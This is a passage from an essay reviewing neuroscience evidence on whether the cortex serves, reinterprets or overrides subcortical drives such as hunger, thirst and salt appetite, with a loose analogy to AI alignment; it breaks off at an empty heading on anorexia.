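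In a 2020 post about the experiment, Steven Byrnes argued that the kinds of reinforcement learning that fail are those that learn what is rewarding only by observing past rewards. These include some systems that plan ahead, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. A planner that could evaluate imagined situations with its true reward function would succeed. Byrnes doubts that a brain can do this, because the true function depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and large calculations below the cortex, and the brain can't easily reproduce all of that for an imagined situation.

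Byrnes suggested instead that a thought assessor, trained by the taste buds, detects when the cortex is representing the taste of salt. An innate circuit then rewards that thought whenever the body is short of sodium. In his corrected version, the reward depends on increases in the expectation of salt, so a rat gains from turning the idea into a plan and loses by dropping it, but gets nothing for continuing to daydream. He rejected a version in which the cortex learns to report thoughts of salt through an output line of its own, because it could also learn to send the report whenever sodium was low, whether or not it was representing salt. He has since marked the whole post as deprecated, saying that it contains "some kernels of truth" along with many mistakes.

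### The cortex's share in the result

To look for the brain regions involved in the reversal, Robinson and Berridge studied 21 other rats. Some encountered the lever while sodium-deficient, and others served as comparisons. The researchers counted neurons containing Fos, a protein that neurons make after a burst of activity. By far the largest increase was in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. In the cortex, the infralimbic area showed a clear increase. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, also seemed more active, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. Fos shows only that a region was active, so neither these counts nor the rats' behavior establishes that the cortex caused the reversal. To find that out, someone would have to repeat the test in rats whose cortex had been removed or silenced.

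The behaviour is also less clever than it first looks. Byrnes called it a foresighted plan, yet gnawing the lever had never produced any brine. Robinson and Berridge describe the lever as a "motivational magnet" that attracts the animal. They also cite experiments in which sodium-deficient rats had to choose an action by remembering what it had earned them. Those rats often failed to seek salt until they had tasted it again while deficient. In other experiments, deficient rats did work a lever that had been paired with salt or return to a place where they had found it. Still, the new need seems to have changed the rats' reactions to a cue more reliably than it changed their deliberate choices. This weakens the brine experiment as an example of a clever planner working for a simple drive.

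The rats had to remember that this lever meant salt, even though that knowledge had never been useful to them before. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, offer a possible reason why a brain would keep such knowledge. They simulated a learner with too little memory to keep track of its whole environment. It could use that memory to learn either the paths that led to the current reward or the general layout. Learning the paths worked better while the reward stayed in place, but learning the layout worked better immediately after the reward moved. They propose that the cortex specialises in the layout while circuits below it specialise in reward. This is a theory, so far without animal data. If it is right, much of what the cortex does for the drives is to learn things that are of no current use to them.

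### Hunger and thirst in cortical activity

Recordings from mice show the effect of a need on the cortex much more directly. In *Homeostatic circuits selectively gate food cue responses in insular cortex*, Livneh, Ramesh and colleagues (2017) used an implanted prism to record individual neurons in the insular cortex while mice saw visual cues. In hungry mice, the neurons responded more to the cue for food than to other cues. In full mice, this preference disappeared. When the researchers artificially activated AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells that promote hunger, the hungry pattern came back, even though the insular cortex also receives several bodily signals of fullness. They traced a pathway from the AgRP neurons to the insular cortex through the thalamus and the amygdala.

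*Key Link Between Brain Circuits Governing Hunger and Cravings Revealed*, a press release from the researchers' hospital published by Neuroscience News, adds that the mice needed these insular neurons to respond to food cues. Of the rodent findings, this comes closest to showing that the cortex contributes to getting food.

Thirst has a similar effect on a far larger scale. Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice. One smell meant that licking a spout would bring water, and another meant that it wouldn't. Thirsty mice nearly always licked after the first smell, until they had drunk enough and stopped, after 226 trials on average.

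When a mouse was thirsty, the water smell triggered activity that spread to every recorded region within about 0.3 seconds, more than half a second before the first lick. Once the same mouse had drunk its fill, the smell triggered only a brief response. Even before any smell, about a third of the neurons had different background activity depending on whether the mouse was thirsty.

Allen and colleagues then stimulated thirst-sensing neurons in seven mice that had stopped drinking. These neurons sit in the subfornical organ, a tiny structure that monitors the blood. The researchers count it as part of the hypothalamic thirst circuit. The mice started licking for water again, and activity across the brain moved back towards the pattern it had shown when they were thirsty. Both effects ended when the stimulation stopped. This is good evidence that a small group of subcortical cells can change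 the way much of the cortex processes a smell.

The change was incomplete, however. Allen and colleagues trained a statistical decoder to tell from a region's activity whether the mouse was thirsty or sated. During stimulation, the decoder classified activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, the insular cortex and part of the motor cortex as thirsty. It still classified activity in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex as sated. The researchers suggest that those two regions had access to other information, such as a memory of having just drunk a lot.

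Livneh's group found something similar in a follow-up, *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex* (2020). When they activated hunger or thirst neurons in sated mice, the animals went back to seeking food or water, but the ongoing activity of the insular cortex continued to reflect satiety. A cue for food or water briefly shifted that activity towards the pattern that normally follows a meal or a drink, as if the cortex were predicting the result of consuming it. Allen and colleagues had instead found that activity in the insula resembled thirst under stimulation, but their main decoding analysis included only two recordings from it, and the two groups may have sampled different parts. *Stereotyped goal-directed manifold dynamics in the insular cortex* (Talpir and Livneh, 2024) later found that the anticipatory patterns were nearly the same in different mice,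 and whether the need was natural or artificial. The patterns reflected the expectation of a reward in the task rather than licking or taste.

The artificially hungry mouse has the hypothalamic signal for hunger without the need. Part of its cortex carries the information that its body does not need food, but the mouse looks for food anyway. If this is service, the mouse's brain is serving the signal rather than the benefit that the signal evolved to secure.

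### From hunger to dopamine

Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) studied how a need changes the value of a cue in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*. They trained eleven mice with two tones. After one tone, the mice could get food by poking their noses into one of two ports, and after the other tone they could get water from the other port. Mice that had gone without food overnight completed 68% of the food trials correctly and 29% of the water trials. Mice that had gone without water showed almost exactly the reverse.

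Most of the dopamine neurons responded to both tones, but more strongly to whichever tone predicted what the animal lacked. When the researchers activated the AgRP neurons in five mice that had eaten freely, correct food trials rose from 22% to 65%. The dopamine response to the food tone rose above its level in natural hunger, while the response to the water tone did not change. Since the same dopamine neurons respond to both tones, the brain must distinguish food from water before the signals reach them. Mamaligas and colleagues mention the pathway through the cortex as one place where this could happen.

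This experiment comes closest to testing whether the cortex serves the subcortex. The animals knew two actions, each of which got them a different thing, and when experimenters artificially induced one need, the animals favoured the action that met it. But a rodent may not need a cortex to poke its nose into one of two holes.

In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) activated AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, in mice and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The average dopamine level did not rise when food was absent, but it rose far more than usual when food was present. The dopamine response to cocaine fell. Hunger appears to work by reducing inhibition of the dopamine neurons, since it cut the rate of inhibitory signals reaching them by about half.

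The effect depended on learning. Unfamiliar chocolate pellets caused only a modest response at first, but a much larger one after the mice had eaten some. Silencing the dopamine neurons during the first five minutes with food made mice eat less over the following half hour. Silencing them only as a mouse approached the food reduced how much it ate but not how often it approached.

Bacharach and colleagues stimulated six outputs of the AgRP neurons separately and found that the output to another part of the hypothalamus had the strongest effect on dopamine. So hunger can make food more rewarding by a route that begins inside the hypothalamus and, as far as these results show, need not pass through the cortex. Not all drives work the same way. Bacharach and colleagues found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens reduced the eating caused by AgRP neurons, but *Limbic control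 over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking them had no effect on salt appetite.

### Patients with prefrontal damage

Studies of brain damage can show whether a part of the cortex is necessary, and the best-known human cases involve the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. People with damage there often do well on tests of intelligence and memory but make disastrous decisions about money, work and other people. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed, in his somatic marker hypothesis, that when someone considers an option, this region brings back the bodily state that followed similar choices in the past, such as a tight stomach. In his account, the feeling steers the person away from bad options before they have finished reasoning about them.

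Damasio and his colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay large sums but lose money in the long run, and the other two pay less but make money overall. Healthy people gradually move to the better decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad one. The patients kept drawing from the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand. Damasio's group concluded that healthy players start to choose well before they know which decks are better.

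Tiago Maia and James McClelland disputed that last conclusion in 2004. They gave the task to healthy volunteers and questioned them in much more detail as they played. Volunteers who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so their choices could be explained without an unconscious bodily signal. The patients' failure also has another possible explanation. The bad decks look attractive in the early draws, so a patient who has trouble giving up a first preference would do badly even with normal bodily feelings.

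Maia and McClelland's objection weakens the claim that the body guides the choice. The patients' difficulties are still real, and this part of the cortex clearly matters for learning from consequences. But even if Damasio were right, the task would be indirect evidence that the cortex serves bodily needs, because the players were trying to win money and bodily feelings only helped them do it. The cortex would be using bodily signals more than working to meet a bodily need.

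### What the rest of the brain can do alone

The rats and cats that still eat, groom and fight without a cortex have more than a hypothalamus and brainstem. They keep the striatum, the amygdala and the thalamus, and those structures learn. Farrell and Toyoizumi note that animals may not need the cortex even for a complicated skill once practice has made it almost automatic. A laboratory mouse that has done hundreds of trials with the same smell or tone may well have reached that point. The wave of activity that Allen and colleagues saw in the mouse cortex might then accompany the licking without being necessary for it.

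The subcortex is also more complex than the usual picture suggests. Drinking relieves thirst long before the body has absorbed the water, because the brain has learned to predict that water in the mouth will soon mean water in the body. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, tested this with sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but its body doesn't take up the water. The thirst neurons still became less active, in proportion to the amount drunk, and stayed that way for tens of minutes. The effect faded after repeated sham drinking, which shows that the relief is not an innate reflex and that the brain revises its prediction when it keeps failing.

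This is the kind of quick correction that Byrnes's account of digestion relies on. It also means that the thirst signal the cortex is supposed to serve is partly learned. Liu and colleagues' result doesn't by itself show where the learning happens. If it happens in the thirst circuit, the subcortex is more capable than people usually assume when they draw the comparison with AI. If it happens elsewhere and reaches the thirst neurons from above, the more capable system already helps determine when the less capable one is satisfied.

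### Animals with little else to do

The rodent experiments show convincingly that needs redirect activity in the cortex. They can't show much about whether the cortex serves those needs loyally, because the animals had so few ways to act against them. Allen and colleagues held each mouse's head still, so it could do little except lick or not lick. Mamaligas and colleagues' mice had two holes to choose between. Robinson and Berridge's rats had three levers, none of which did anything. No animal in these studies could quiet its hunger with something other than food, or had a reason to put up with thirst. A cortex inclined to exploit or override a drive would therefore have behaved the same in these experiments as one that served it.

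*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023) describes a harder choice, faced by mice that were hungry and thirsty at the same time. The mice tended to stay with one need for a while and then switch to the other at unpredictable moments, and activity changed together in many regions in and below the cortex. But the conflict was between two drives, so either choice served a drive.

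People have many more options. A thirsty person may buy a bottle of water, hold out until a meeting ends or, during Ramadan, wait for sunset. The evidence about how people pursue these options is much thinner. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* (2022) uses brain imaging to trace a statistical chain from a thirst-sensing area next to the hypothalamus, through large networks involved in spontaneous thought, to the intention to drink. This evidence is correlational and does not cover what people do once they intend to drink.

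## Evidence that the cortex reinterprets subcortical signals

Many of the signals that people get are more open to interpretation than the hunger of a caged mouse, which can do little about it except look for food. Byrnes describes a runner close to the finishing line and someone eating a favourite spicy dish. Sensors in the runner's legs and the diner's mouth are sending their usual warnings, yet neither person would say they were in pain. If the cortex determines what such a signal means, it also helps determine what would count as serving it. Patel's example of choosing a mate assumes this, since the cortex has to work out who is successful.

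The clearest evidence comes from experiments that keep a stimulus the same and change only what people believe about it.

### One smell with two labels

de Araujo, Rolls and colleagues (2005), in *Cognitive Modulation of Olfactory Processing*, used isovaleric acid mixed with cheddar flavouring, which people can take for either cheese or sweat. Twelve men lay in a brain scanner and smelled it for eight seconds at a time while a screen showed the words "cheddar cheese" or "body odor". After each trial they rated the smell from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). The average was −0.10 under the cheese label and −0.86 under the other. The men thought the smell equally strong either way, and a separate test on eleven people found that the labels didn't change how they breathed in.

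The smell produced more activity in the medial (inner) orbitofrontal cortex, near its border with the anterior cingulate cortex, when it was labeled as cheese. Activity there rose and fell with the men's ratings. The amygdala showed a similar but statistically weaker effect.

The men also rated clean air, giving it 0.02 when it was labelled cheese and −0.40 when it was labelled body odour. The labels alone therefore produced a gap of 0.42, more than half the 0.76 gap they produced with a real smell. The men may have imagined a smell, as de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge, or they may partly have been rating the words. The amygdala's response is better evidence that a word can change how the brain handles an actual odour, because the labels had little effect on that response when the men smelled clean air. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025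 review by Edmund Rolls, reports that words also change the reward value of tastes and touches. Rolls worked on the odour experiment, so his review is not an independent check on it.

### One wine at several prices

Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, told volunteers that they would taste five different wines. In fact there were three. Trei (2008), in *Baba Shiv*, explains that a $5 wine also appeared as a $45 one and a $90 wine also appeared as a $10 one, while a third kept its true price of $35. (Trei mentions eleven volunteers, all male students, but Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* gives the number as 20.)

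People liked the same wine more when they thought it cost more, and their medial orbitofrontal cortex was more active. When they later tasted the wines without prices, they liked the cheapest one best. Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, told Caltech that the brain activity was, strictly speaking, "the only hard finding". He said he had no hard evidence that the pleasure itself changed, though he found it hard to believe that it hadn't.

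Plassmann later worked on a larger version that added a tasting with no price shown. In *How context alters value*, Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) bought three wines that each cost €12 and presented each of them at €3, €6 and €18. They recruited 54 people but excluded 24, mostly for moving their heads in the scanner. The remaining 30 rated the wines on a nine-point scale, giving them an average of 4.19 at €3 and 5.21 at €18. A week later, the participants tasted the wines without a price and gave them 5.03. The high price had therefore barely raised the ratings, and most of the difference came from the low price reducing them. The comparison is a little rough, since the later tasting took place outside the scanner and with bigger sips.

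Activity in the ventral striatum and two parts of the prefrontal cortex statistically accounted for some of the price effect, but none of these results survived the strictest correction for searching the whole brain. It's also unclear how early price affects the processing of a taste. Obert (2008) reports in *Expensive Wine Just Tastes Better* that price did not affect the primary taste areas in the original experiment, but Schmidt and colleagues did find a response to price there.

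### Whether the subcortex responds differently

The amygdala and the striatum lie beneath the cortex, but both belong to Byrnes's learning subsystem, so changes in them don't show that belief has altered anything in the hypothalamus or brainstem. *Why you think that $100 bottle of wine is better* (Bownds, 2008) reproduces a figure from the original wine experiment showing that activity in the midbrain, the top of the brainstem, also rose with how much people liked each liquid. That correlation doesn't separate the effect of price from the effect of taste.

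In a more recent and more relevant experiment, Elena Mainetto, Margaret Westwater and colleagues gave 99 young adults drinks containing either sugar or artificial sweetener and manipulated which one they expected. According to Scimex's *Would an artificial sweetener by any other name taste as sweet?*, people enjoyed the sweetener more when they expected sugar, and enjoyed sugar less when they expected sweetener. Neuroscience News' *Trick the Brain, Taste the Reward* reports that the dopaminergic midbrain responded to the nutrient content people expected.

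So a belief can affect activity in the brainstem. But the prediction error that dopamine neurons signal depends on learned values as well as innate reward. Someone who believes that a drink contains sugar may expect more from swallowing it, which raises the learned value even though the signal from the tongue doesn't change. A brain scan can't distinguish this from a change in the innate reward. The experiments therefore support the view that belief changes how the brain as a whole evaluates a taste, but they don't show that it changes the innate part of that evaluation.

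### What a racing heart means

Some psychologists have made the bolder claim that people work out which emotion they are feeling from their situation. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer tested this in 1962. According to *Understanding Emotions*, a 2021 review, they told 185 men they were studying how a vitamin injection affected eyesight. Most of the injections were actually adrenaline, which makes the heart race, and only some of the men knew what to expect from it. Each man then spent time with an actor who behaved either playfully or angrily. Schachter and Singer believed that arousal feels much the same in every emotion, so they expected a man who couldn't explain his racing heart to look for an explanation around him and feel cheerful or angry depending on how the actor behaved.

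The experiment is famous, but the effect has proved hard to repeat. When Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo tried the cheerful version again in 1979, men with unexplained arousal were no happier than men who had received a placebo. Later claims about misattributed feelings have also been hard to reproduce. Inzlicht and Al-Khindi reported that leading people to blame their anxiety on something else changed the brain's electrical response to their own mistakes, but *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* (2016) describes a failed attempt to reproduce this.

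Much better evidence comes from mice. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, made the heart muscle of mice sensitive to light and fitted each mouse with a vest that held a small lamp over its chest. The lamp could drive the heart at 900 beats a minute, in half-second bursts every two seconds, without drugs or any direct effect on the brain.

The mice didn't seem to mind this in itself, since they spent as much time on the side of a box where the lamp was on as on the side where it was off. But in a raised maze with some walled arms and some exposed ones, they avoided the exposed arms more than ordinary mice did. With the lamp on, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water as readily as ordinary mice until the researchers made one press in ten deliver a mild shock. The ordinary mice then carried on, but the mice with racing hearts slowed down,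 and three of the eight never finished the session.

Hsueh and colleagues then silenced the posterior insular cortex, which had become more active when the heart sped up, and the anxious behaviour lessened. The study shows directly that the effect of a bodily signal depends on the setting and that the cortex contributes to that effect. How the cortex contributes is less certain, because the insula receives information from the heart. Silencing it may have blocked information about the fast heartbeat rather than any interpretation of it.

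The result also only partly fits Schachter and Singer's theory. If arousal had no meaning of its own, a racing heart should make an animal more eager when things are going well. The mice pressed no faster for safe water, although they may already have been pressing as fast as they wanted to. The only effect Hsueh and colleagues saw was more caution, which suggests that a fast heartbeat has some meaning of its own.

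### Constructed emotions and innate circuits

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives the cortex a much larger role. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain always uses past experience to predict what the body will need and what it is about to sense. A churning stomach becomes dread in a hospital corridor, or longing at an airport, when the brain categorises it using concepts learned from language and culture. Her main evidence is that the same emotion takes different forms. One angry man shouts, another goes quiet and a third smiles at his boss, and researchers have not found a facial expression, a pattern of heartbeat or a place in the brain that goes with all anger and nothing else. If she is right, the cortex helps to create fear rather than just receiving it from the subcortex and acting on it.

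Panksepp and others who believe in basic emotions reply that circuits below the cortex can produce organised emotional behaviour without learned concepts. *Identification of a novel perifornical-hypothalamic-area-projecting serotonergic system that inhibits innate panic* (2024) gives an example. Researchers used light to activate neurons in one small part of the hypothalamus in five rats. Although nothing in the cage had threatened the animals, their heart rate and blood pressure rose sharply. They stood still for long periods with bulging eyes and then ran, and they spent less time with other rats.

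Barrett can fairly answer that bulging eyes and running are not the same as feeling afraid, but then the dispute is partly about what the word "emotion" should cover. The reactions matter more than the word to the question of whether the cortex serves the subcortex, because the theory being tested is that innate reactions train the cortex.

Byrnes partly agrees with both sides, and his position seems the most reasonable. Barrett's book persuaded him that words such as "anger" group together very different bodily responses. He therefore expects the hypothalamus and brainstem to contain dozens or hundreds of narrower reactions, each with its own effects on the heart, face and hormones, rather than one circuit for anger and another for fear. The reaction to a scuttling spider need not resemble the reaction to looking over a cliff, though English speakers learn to call both fear. On this view,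 people's concepts strongly affect how they group and name the reactions, but have much less effect on the reactions themselves. The wine results are consistent with this, since a false price moved the average rating by only about one point out of nine.

### How much of adult motivation is innate

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in neuroscience, thinks something similar is true of values. In his view, the innate rewards leave much undecided. They motivate people to eat, keep warm and avoid injury, but most adults in rich countries meet those needs early in the day, and nobody could predict what they will do with the rest of it by looking at their brainstem.

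Millidge's explanation relies on the same reward learning as before, but he proposes that the basal ganglia learn the value of concepts in the cortex's model of the world as well as the value of raw sensations. "Justice" can therefore acquire value much as a flash of light does when juice follows it. A person can then want justice in situations unrelated to those in which she was rewarded. Millidge calls such values linguistic because language shapes the concepts and lets people pass them on. Two babies with identical drives could grow up to hold different values if raised in different societies, with one admiring revenge and the other forgiveness.

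Byrnes thinks the innate basis of human values is broader than Millidge suggests. He argues that a person who is neither hungry nor cold still wants status, and he puts impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry. He also doubts that words themselves are important, because people easily value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not the other, and they often struggle to put their values into words. Millidge replies that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general. He accepts that status brings innate reward and that such rewards shape adults considerably, but he doubts that status directly explains most of what people do.

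Their remaining disagreement is clearest over people's desires about their own desires. Millidge notes that many people want to live less by instinct and habit and more by deliberate plans, which looks like the cortex developing standards of its own. Byrnes explains this with an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which people intend to learn Swahili but don't, because they find the thought of studying it rewarding but not the studying itself. Byrnes thinks the intention is attractive mainly because of the drive for status. People's ambitions for themselves would then seem more coherent than their ordinary desires because the ambitions come largely from one drive, while ordinary desires come from hundreds.

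Byrnes's account is clever, but the drive for status could equally explain why somebody boasts of living by impulse. It would be more convincing if people who care very little for admiration, as some psychopaths seem to, also turned out to have few plans for improving themselves.

Even if Byrnes is right that every motive has an innate origin, some motives may no longer serve the drives they came from. Byrnes says that he wants to act with integrity even when he is certain that nobody will find out, like the woman who returns a lost wallet unseen. His statement is compatible with Millidge's view.

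### When a new meaning still serves the drive

Rangel argued that it makes sense for the brain to take account of price. Taste is a noisy measure of quality and price usually rises with quality, so a good estimate uses both. Suppose a wine deserves 5 points out of 9 judging by its taste, but only 2 judging by its price of €3. If the brain gives taste three times as much weight as price, its estimate is (3 × 5 + 2)/4 = 4.25. These invented numbers show how a sensible taster could arrive at a rating close to the one that Schmidt and colleagues recorded for the "cheap" wine. The tasters misjudged the wine because the experimenters had lied to them about its price.

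The sweetener experiment makes the point more strongly. The tongue can't tell whether a sweet drink contains energy, but someone who reads the label can. If she enjoys a drink less because she knows it has no sugar in it, her enjoyment follows what sweetness evolved to secure more closely than the signal from her tongue does. Here reinterpretation does better than obedience. (Deliberately thinking about a feeling in a new way so as to resist it is a different matter.)

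Modern forms of status can work in the same way. A young chemist who learns to be thrilled by citations serves her desire for approval well, as long as the people she admires think more of chemists with citations. If they begin to look down on her publication list, she will stop getting the reward, and under the simple learning rule the thrill should fade. In the earlier example, the learner corrected half of its error each time, so a value that no longer led to reward would halve with each disappointment.

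A value that doesn't fade is a harder case. A man might keep a promise to his dead mother for forty years, at some sacrifice, without telling anyone. Byrnes's model can explain him if he sometimes pictures her approval, because thought assessors respond to imagined people as well as to real ones. His drive for approval would then still get its signal. Alternatively, the reward may have stopped long ago and he has kept the goal anyway, in which case the promise has replaced whatever the drive was for. His behavior would look the same either way, so researchers would have to weaken his response to imagined approval and see whether he gradually lost interest in the promise.

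The experiments with smells and wines provide little evidence about whether the body eventually corrects a false label, because they lasted only hours. A longer experiment could give people sweetener labelled as sugar every day for several weeks. If their extra enjoyment of the mislabelled drink wore off, as the relief of thirst did after repeated sham drinking, the body would still be correcting the cortex's interpretation of the drink.

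## Evidence that the cortex overrides drives

Reinterpretation changes what will satisfy a drive, as when a person comes to see fried crickets as lunch, but the drive is usually still satisfied. A hunger striker leaves his hunger unsatisfied, sometimes until he dies. If the cortex can cause this, Patel's picture of a brainstem that keeps the cortex aligned is at best incomplete.

### The robot's rebellion

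The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich has made the best-known argument that the cortex can override drives. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), he describes living things as robots, or vehicles, that evolution built to copy genes, and argues that humans are robots that can rebel. Metapsychology's review of the book describes two parts of the mind. The "autonomous set of systems", or TASS, responds automatically to things like food and danger, while a slower analytic system deals with problems too complex for a fixed response. Evolution favoured the analytic system because flexible reasoning helped genes spread, but people can also use it to examine their impulses and notice when one would lead to something they don't want.

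In Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich describes a crucial ability he calls decoupling, which means representing a goal one doesn't currently have and using it to criticise the goals one does have. For example, a smoker who craves a cigarette can imagine not craving one, and prefer that.

Stanovich doesn't count every overridden impulse as a rebellion, because people also absorb ideas from their culture, and these can control them as automatically as hunger does. Susan Blackmore, reviewing the book, lists martyrdom among the harmful results. In Stanovich's view, then, a man who starves for a cause may not be pursuing his own goals.

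The argument also fits the cortex and subcortex only roughly. Practised skills such as reading are automatic but depend on the cortex. Using contraception goes against the genes, which is different from going against a drive. A better example of override is the person tempted by a chocolate bar in Prospect's *what drives the human*, though Prospect adds that the automatic systems often win.

### Turning down reward in rats

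Stanovich's argument is about reasoning, whichever parts of the brain do it. In *Prefrontal cortical regulation of brainwide circuit dynamics and reward-related behavior* (2016), Ferenczi, Zalocusky and colleagues tested directly whether the frontal cortex can weaken the pull of a reward. They made neurons in rats sensitive to light so they could control chosen groups of cells while the animals lay awake in a brain scanner.

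When the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in the rats' midbrains, activity in the striatum rose. The rats also learned to press a lever for the stimulation, and those with the largest response in the ventral striatum preferred that lever most strongly. The researchers then used a pulse of blue light to make neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex easier to excite until a pulse of yellow light ended the effect. While the prefrontal neurons were easier to excite, the same dopamine stimulation produced a smaller response in the striatum.

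Behaviour changed too. Seven rats explored two chambers and got dopamine stimulation whenever they were in one of them. They favoured that chamber for the first ten minutes, had no preference for the next ten, while the prefrontal cortex was more excitable, and favoured it again for the last ten. Natural rewards also became somewhat less appealing. Over twelve days, eight rats' preference for sugar water fell mildly on the days they received the light, while ten comparison rats kept choosing it about 90% of the time. The treated rats also spent less time with a young rat. They moved around as much as the others and took a normal interest in new objects, so they weren't simply sluggish.

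The experiment by Ferenczi and colleagues is good causal evidence that the cortex can suppress reward seeking, but much weaker evidence of override, which requires a drive that is still active. They were trying to reproduce anhedonia, the loss of interest and pleasure common in depression. A rat that has lost interest in sugar is more like a depressed man who leaves his dinner than a dieter who wants pudding and turns it down. The rats also had no goal that sugar would have interfered with.

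The medial prefrontal cortex does more than suppress drives. Cover, Kesner and colleagues (2021), in *Whole brain dynamics during optogenetic self-stimulation of the medial prefrontal cortex*, found that mice will lick a spout to have this area stimulated. *From Desire to Dread*, a review of food avoidance, describes work by Richard and Berridge in which stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex increased the desire to eat. Stimulating the infralimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal area, suppressed both eating and fearful behaviour. Robinson and Berridge also saw activity rise in the infralimbic cortex when salt-starved rats approached the lever they had previously avoided.

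### Dieters and doughnuts

Most of the human evidence is correlational. *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System* (Hare, Camerer and Rangel, 2009) reports a brain-imaging study of 37 dieters. Each dieter rated 50 foods for taste and health, then chose between one food they had rated neutral on both and each of the others. One choice, picked at random, determined what they actually ate. Nineteen dieters turned down most of the foods they liked but considered unhealthy, while the other eighteen chose by taste alone.

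Some neuroscientists thought that self-control was a contest between two valuation systems, an impatient one that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and a patient one that included the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. Hare and colleagues found a single value signal. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial area rose with how much the dieter wanted the food overall. Among the self-controlled dieters it reflected health as well as taste, and among the others only taste. The dorsolateral area was more active when people resisted, but its activity didn't follow the health ratings, as it should have if it were calculating a rival value. Hare and colleagues concluded that it changes how much health counts in the ventromedial signal. Roughly,

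value = (weight on taste × taste) + (weight on health × health)

Suppose a doughnut scores 2 for taste and −2 for health. A dieter who puts all the weight on taste gives it a value of 2 and eats it. One who puts 0.4 on taste and 0.6 on health gives it 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and doesn't eat it. On this account, self-control comes from giving health enough weight and doesn't need a separate veto.

The dorsolateral finding has not held up well. Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated the study with 80 people. Only six met all three original criteria for a self-controller, so the researchers used a slightly relaxed version of one criterion, which fifteen people met. Activity in the ventromedial area again tracked how much people wanted each food. It also reflected health ratings among the self-controllers but not among the others, though the difference between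 the groups, which the original study had not tested, was not statistically significant. However, the self-controllers showed no extra dorsolateral activity when they resisted, and if anything they showed less.

Scholz and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the original methods, which took the single most responsive point in each person's dorsolateral area. With this method, they found more activity when people resisted temptation than when they gave in. But they found the same difference in white matter, the brain's wiring, which should have nothing to do with resisting temptation.

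Other studies still link the dlPFC to restraint. *Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2018) reports this link in 41 female students, but the replication deserves more weight because it was preregistered and about twice the size. In any case, both areas are part of the cortex, and neither Hare nor Scholz measured hunger or activity in the hypothalamus. Their results concern how people weigh a tempting taste against a long-term aim and don't show what happened to the drive.

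### Talking oneself out of a feeling

Reappraisal means deliberately reinterpreting something to change how one feels about it. Someone shown a photograph of a bleeding man might tell himself that the man is an actor. *Cognitive reappraisal of emotion* (Buhle et al., 2014) combined 48 brain-imaging studies, most of which asked people to reduce a negative feeling. Control regions in the cortex became more active, as did the lateral temporal cortex, which helps represent meaning. The amygdala was the only emotional region where activity changed consistently. The researchers propose that the control regions change what the picture means to the person, and the amygdala then responds less to the new meaning.

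Reappraisal would then be a case of reinterpretation, even though people use it to resist a feeling. Byrnes also puts the amygdala on the learning side of his division, and the meta-analysis found no consistent change in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

Much larger samples have since cast doubt on even the amygdala result. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40 datasets covering 2,175 people. People with more activity in the supposed control circuits were no better at reducing their negative feelings. People whose amygdala activity fell more reported more relief, but the correlation was only 0.08. In the four largest samples (730 people in total), reappraisal did not change amygdala activity on average, and the control circuits were also active when people merely looked at unpleasant pictures.

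Timing may explain why some studies find no drop in the amygdala's response during reappraisal. Pierce, Blair and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraisal-related downregulation of amygdala BOLD activation*, found that the response fell only late in each trial, after the picture-viewing period, so a study that measured only the earlier part would miss the drop. People can clearly talk themselves out of some fears, but brain imaging does not yet provide solid evidence that they do so by using the prefrontal cortex to suppress a subcortical structure.

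### Refusing food and sex

More extreme examples come from outside the laboratory. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in the Maze Prison in Northern Ireland, after between 46 and 73 days without food. They could have eaten at any time. They were demanding, among other things, to wear their own clothes and to be excused from prison work, and the body has no sensor for either of these goals.

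A hunger strike is therefore hard to explain as service to hunger, however loosely one defines service. It is less clear how active the hunger remains, because strikers often report that the pangs fade after the first few days, as the body switches to burning fat, though weakness and pain get worse.

Lifelong celibacy prevents reproduction, but it puts less pressure on the person because people can survive without sex. The desire can persist. Augustine complained in his *Confessions* that he still had sexual dreams years after giving up sex. But celibate life probably attracts some people who never felt much desire, so the number of monks and nuns is a poor guide to how many people have overridden a strong drive.

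### Anorexia nervosa

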